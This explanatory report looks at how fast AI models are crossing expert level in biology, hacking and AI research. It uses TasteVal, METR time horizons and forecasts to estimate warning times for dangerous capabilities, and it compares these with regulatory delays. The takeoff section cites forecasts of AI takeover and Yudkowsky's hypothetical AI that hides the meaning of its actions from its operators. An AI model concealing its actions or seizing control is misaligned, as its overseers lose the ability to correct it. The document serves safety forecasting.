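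AI has also improved at work that requires judgement, though from a lower level. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the AI evaluations that Claude Opus 5.5 designed as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's staff still found none of Claude's evaluations useful.

### Choosing experiments

A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. The participant, a person or a model, describes an experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The participant then decides what to try next. All participants have the same coding assistant and 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

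The test has eight tasks, such as choosing training data and adapting an existing model to a new purpose. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

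The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs to reach a given score}}{\text{computing time the model needs to reach it}}$$

Jaffe and Sherburn set the target at the final score of whichever did worse, the AI or the expert. OpenAI's o1, for example, had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning that the expert needed about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the result varied greatly from task to task.

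Each task had an average of three experts, and the best of three people chosen at random typically outperforms about three-quarters of the group they come from. The best attempt is therefore a fairly demanding standard, but well short of the best in the world. No beginners took part, so the earliest result, 0.03 for GPT-4 in June 2023, can't be placed within the human range. We know only that models went from a small fraction of a good expert's efficiency to more than double it in a little over three years.

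Most of that improvement came at the end. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). But the quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. One likely reason is that scores level off late in a run, so a researcher who does slightly better overall can reach the expert's final score much sooner. The three-month figure is useful for estimating how much computing time AI could save, but it overstates how fast the research is getting better.

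The models still had some weaknesses as researchers. The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no components new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this doesn't show that the models are less inventive than people, and 40 hours of computing may be too little to invent something new.

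TasteVal gives every researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test how well they choose problems, which may be the hardest part of research to automate. Its experiments are also small and quick to score. The experts' attempts cost $9,123 on average, including their pay, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. The model might have done considerably better with an equal budget.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research inside a leading company. METR examined Anthropic's work in October 2026 and, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

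Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Faster work at Anthropic also doesn't show that its models are better researchers than people, since its staff were still working alongside them.

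### Why biology came first

Models passed experts on written biology questions in early 2024, started solving expert-level hacking tasks in 2025 and passed good experts at designing AI experiments in 2026. Computing power, automatic scoring and human ceilings do not all fit this order equally well.

| | Computing power | Automatic scoring | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Same leading models | Weak, because the answers are open-ended | Low: experts scored 38% to 48% |
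| Hacking | Same leading models, with long attempts | Exact | Experience needed, not a measured score |
| AI research | Same leading models, plus computing for experiments | Exact in TasteVal, rare in research as a whole | Best of about three experts |

Growth in training compute can't explain the order of the three crossings, because the same general-purpose models take all these tests. It does help explain why all three were so much faster than the crossing in chess. The differences among them may depend more on how much computing power a model uses while working. AISI found that models kept making progress on The Last Ones up to its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In TasteVal, making one model think much longer between experiments raised its efficiency by an estimated factor of 1.38, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no effect.

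Ease of automatic scoring poorly explains the order in which AI crosses the human range in these three fields. A program can tell at once whether a model has retrieved the hidden text in a hacking test, so on that explanation hacking should have come first and biology last. Ease of scoring better explains differences within each field. For example, models do well on AI experiments with a clear score but worse at designing tests that METR's staff have to judge.

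In a small experiment in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method and all scores from the model on four tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057, and the later Opus 5.0's fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Both models were about half as efficient without scores, but the proportional improvement from the older to the newer was at least as large as with them. At the recent rate of progress, halving efficiency delays progress by three or four months.

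Four tasks are too few to establish even the fall in efficiency. The experiment also tested only the effect of scores that a model sees while it works, so developers may still need automatic scoring to train models. But the experiment provides no evidence that progress is slower on research problems without a clear score.

Differences in human ceilings best fit the order in which AI is crossing the human range in these fields. A biologist knows one specialism well and the rest of the subject much less well, so even people with PhDs scored only 38% on AISI's biology questions. A model trained on the whole literature only has to beat that score. In chemistry, where the experts scored higher, the models' lead was smaller. Tests of hacking and AI research give people hours to work on one problem, where broad knowledge is less of an advantage.

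With only three fields to compare, other explanations fit about as well, such as the number of steps a task requires. Models answered single questions in biology before they could write a whole protocol, and solved isolated hacking exercises before they could take over a network. Even a small chance of error at each step adds up, so models are more likely to fail at longer tasks. If this explains the difference, biology came first because researchers tested it mainly with questions, and complete biological projects may take AI as long to master as the longest tasks in hacking and AI research.

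## How much warning do past crossings predict?

Models have already reached expert level on some tests of hacking, biology and AI research, so the main question now is how much time people will have before AI becomes dangerous in those fields. Warning time is the interval between the first clear sign that a dangerous capability is approaching and its arrival. It starts and ends at different points from crossing time and is usually shorter.

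### Why the warning is shorter than the crossing

AI can become dangerous long before it beats the best human. A model could help a novice write a workable virology protocol without being better than the best virologists. If the danger begins halfway up the human range, only the part of the crossing before that point gives any warning. Some dangers may require more skill than any person has, and people would have longer than the whole crossing to prepare for those.

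Researchers also tend to start measuring late, and a trend reconstructed afterwards gives no warning at the time. TasteVal shows models improving at AI research from June 2023, but it was not published until October 2026.

A test that has become too easy can also make a new model look weaker than it is. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

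Outsiders usually see only the models that companies release. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated in *Timelines Forecast* that companies' internal models were 1.2 months ahead of public ones, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. This gap can hide a change in the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of Anthropic's public models could look like a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but adding its unreleased models makes the acceleration visible.

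Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concluded that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But the public learned of METR's view nearly four months after 15 July, about as long as time horizons now take to double.

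### From one-hour to one-month tasks

Time horizons allow a rough calculation of warning time. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous when it can complete one-month tasks half the time, and people take a one-hour horizon as the first clear sign. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the warning time in months is

$$W = d \,\log_2 \frac{H_{\text{danger}}}{H_{\text{sign}}}$$

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from one hour to one month takes 7.4 doublings. That is 52 months at one doubling every seven months, the long-run rate METR found in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would shorten this to 27 months.

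The rate changed gradually. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, without any very large jumps. The change still shortened the warning considerably. Anyone who extrapolated from the one-hour horizon of March 2025 at seven months per doubling would have expected a 27-hour horizon in about December 2027, but models reached it 13 months earlier.

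The starting point matters as much as the rate.

| Horizon at the first clear sign | Doublings to one month | Warning at 7 months per doubling | Warning at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |
| 1 hour | 7.4 | 52 months | 27 months |
| 8 hours | 4.4 | 31 months | 16 months |
| 27 hours | 2.6 | 18 months | 9 months |

Waiting for an eight-hour horizon instead of acting at one hour loses 11 months of warning at the faster rate. Someone who took the 27-hour result of November 2026 as the first clear sign would have about nine months of warning, or only three if unreleased models were six months ahead. The top row probably overstates the warning, because the doubling from 15 to 30 minutes takes little progress according to Fithian's analysis.

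Errors in the human times matter less. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate.

The danger threshold is much less certain. Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated the time horizon, at 80% success, that an AI would need to do all the coding that an AI company's best engineer does. Jurkovic estimated 1.5 months (16 hours to two working years), and Lifland estimated ten years (one month to 1,200 years). Moving the threshold from one month to ten years would add 25 months of warning at the faster rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to fully automated coding.

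A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard. On METR's typical curve, an AI with a 13-hour horizon would complete a one-month task 10% of the time. An attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once could therefore become dangerous 13 months before the calculated date. On the same curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon already has about a 17% chance of completing a one-month task, though this goes well beyond what METR has tested. A plan that needs 80% reliability would become feasible eight months later than one that needs 50%.

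Finally, the doublings may keep getting faster. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a starting horizon of one hour, that cuts the 52 months to 38 and the 27 months to 19. The trend also implies that the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, so it shouldn't be extrapolated very far.

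### Board games or language-model tests?

People would have decades of warning if dangerous capabilities developed as chess ability did, but a year or two if they developed as performance on recent language-model tests has. The recent tests are the better guide to speed because they measure the same general-purpose models that could help with hacking or biology. These models' effective compute is growing several times as fast as chess programs' did.

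However, the recent tests are biased towards fast, partial crossings. They also involve work with clear answers, whereas a dangerous project may require someone to choose a direction and wait months to learn whether it was right. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, notes that the training behind recent gains in mathematics and code is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. AI may take longer to master such work.

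Models took about two and a half years to master most of the hacking exercises and roughly two years to catch up with experts on written biology questions. Two to three years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the warning for a new dangerous skill, if researchers start testing for it while models are still weak. If they start when models are already close to expert level, the warning could be less than a year.

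Even a long crossing may give little useful warning. The crossing in Go lasted over 30 years, but the first win against a professional came less than two years before its end.

### Steady averages and sudden surprises

Warning time also depends on whether AI improves at a task gradually or all at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) tested which pattern holds across more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience in the relevant jobs gave more than 17,000 ratings of AI models' work. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it as minimally sufficient without edits.

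The researchers use "crashing waves" to mean that AI goes from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding within a short time. They see this pattern in METR's 2025 study of time horizons, where success falls steeply as tasks get longer. When the horizon grows, tasks just beyond it quickly become easy. If success depends only weakly on length, the same growth raises success a little on tasks of every length, like a rising tide.

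Mertens and colleagues found a "rising tide" pattern, in which making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate only slightly, from 60% to about 52%. On METR's typical curve, the same change would lower it from 60% to 17%.

| | METR | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a task ten times as long as one with 60% success | 17% | 52% |
| Time for the horizon to double | 3.6 months | 3.8 months |
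| Time for success at a task to rise from 10% to 90% | About 2 years | About 10–15 years |

The doubling times are almost the same, but going from 10% to 90% success, which multiplies the odds by 81, takes about seven doublings on METR's curve and 47 on the flatter one. Mertens and colleagues also measured yearly gains directly and found 8 to 11 percentage points, somewhat more than their curve and doubling time imply. The range in the last row allows for these gains too.

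They project that models will complete most text-based tasks with 80% to 95% success by 2029, though only to the minimally sufficient standard. They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes that progress doesn't slow down. But their data end in the third quarter of 2025, before the recent acceleration.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Workers estimated how long each task takes and judged the answers themselves. Random errors in the estimated times make success look less dependent on length than it is, and mixing very different jobs can also flatten the curve. But when the researchers analyzed groups of similar occupations separately, even the steepest curve was less than half as steep as METR's, so AI probably improves more gradually at ordinary office work than at METR's software tasks.

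Average performance across thousands of tasks can rise smoothly even when progress in one field is sudden. Imagine 100 fields in which AI goes from useless to expert in six months, with the dates spread evenly over ten years. The average would rise by about ten percentage points a year, roughly what Mertens and colleagues observed, but people in each field would get only six months' notice. Their analysis by occupation makes such an extreme pattern unlikely for office work, but they didn't test skills such as breaking into a defended network.

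Surprise is most likely when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as it does on one of AISI's simulated networks, and the AI cannot recover from errors. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack works 3% of the time. At 95% per step it works 19% of the time, and at 99% it works 72% of the time. A test of single steps would show a modest improvement while the whole attack went from almost always failing to usually succeeding. AI success on expert-level hacking tasks rose about as abruptly, from none of the tasks to most of them within about a year.

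### How fast might AI take off?

In debates about AI risk, "takeoff" means the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky's village idiot argument implied a very short crossing, and he expected a local jump "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, describes the typical version of this scenario, in which a small team with very little computing power builds an unimpressive system that then improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months.

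Paul Christiano defended a more gradual takeoff, which he defined by its effect on the economy. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano reasoned that AI will be very powerful before it is incredibly powerful, and that people will put it to use at that earlier stage, so economic growth would give years of warning.

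Economic change can be a poor warning sign, though. Yudkowsky argued that regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI from transforming much of the economy until it was capable enough to get around them. He also pointed out that continuous progress doesn't guarantee useful warning. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will come before one that can hide all of it, but perhaps by only two hours.

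So far, both early views look partly wrong. AI has improved over years, using enormous amounts of computing power, not in a few hours on a small team's machines. But world output has not doubled within any four-year period either. If AI far beyond human ability arrived next year, it would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though test scores had been rising steadily for years.

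Christiano now expects events to move quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that AI will be able to fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

These forecasts depend on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

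Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of research. AI researchers mainly speed up software, which is only part of the growth in effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and software adds 1.0. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total from 1.7 to 3.4 requires software to add 2.7 orders of magnitude a year, which is 2.7 times its current rate.

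Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so discovering things 2.7 times as fast takes about seven times as much work. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which fits these estimates, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

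If AI that is better at research produces still better AI, warning times will keep shrinking. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, about three to twenty months after they published the forecast.

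Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their scenario of AI taking over AI research. In August, even their group's fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report. By November, the group estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

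That is a reason to doubt the new dates, which rely heavily on one company's data. But it also means that people who follow AI progress full time had less than three months between a forecast that treated this speed-up as very unlikely and evidence that it had happened. Anthropic has since written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated research, and Cotra thinks it already has.

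### How long does it take to respond?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, more than 51 months after the proposal.

A 52-month warning would have been just long enough for those duties to take effect. With a 27-month warning, the danger would have arrived a year before the law came into force, and with a nine-month warning, it would have arrived early in the legislative process. In the 39 months between the law's proposal and its entry into force, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows almost 50-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 1,800-fold. At the faster rate, legislators would be writing rules for systems very different from the ones they had studied.

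The AI Act is a broad law that needed agreement among many countries, so a narrower measure could pass faster. Emergencies also speed governments up, but only to a point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the first COVID vaccine in the United States. Regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice.

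Faster technological progress makes such fixed delays more harmful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a century of progress in ten years to an ordinary century in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Progress at Anthropic may have only doubled in speed, but even at that rate, a law that takes 39 months would arrive after six and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace.

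Governments could save much of this time by passing laws before the danger is clear, with duties that begin when a model reaches a set level on a test. Such laws would avoid the delay in legislating, but not the delay in measurement. They would need tests on which models don't already score near the maximum, and inspectors who can run those tests on models that companies have not released.
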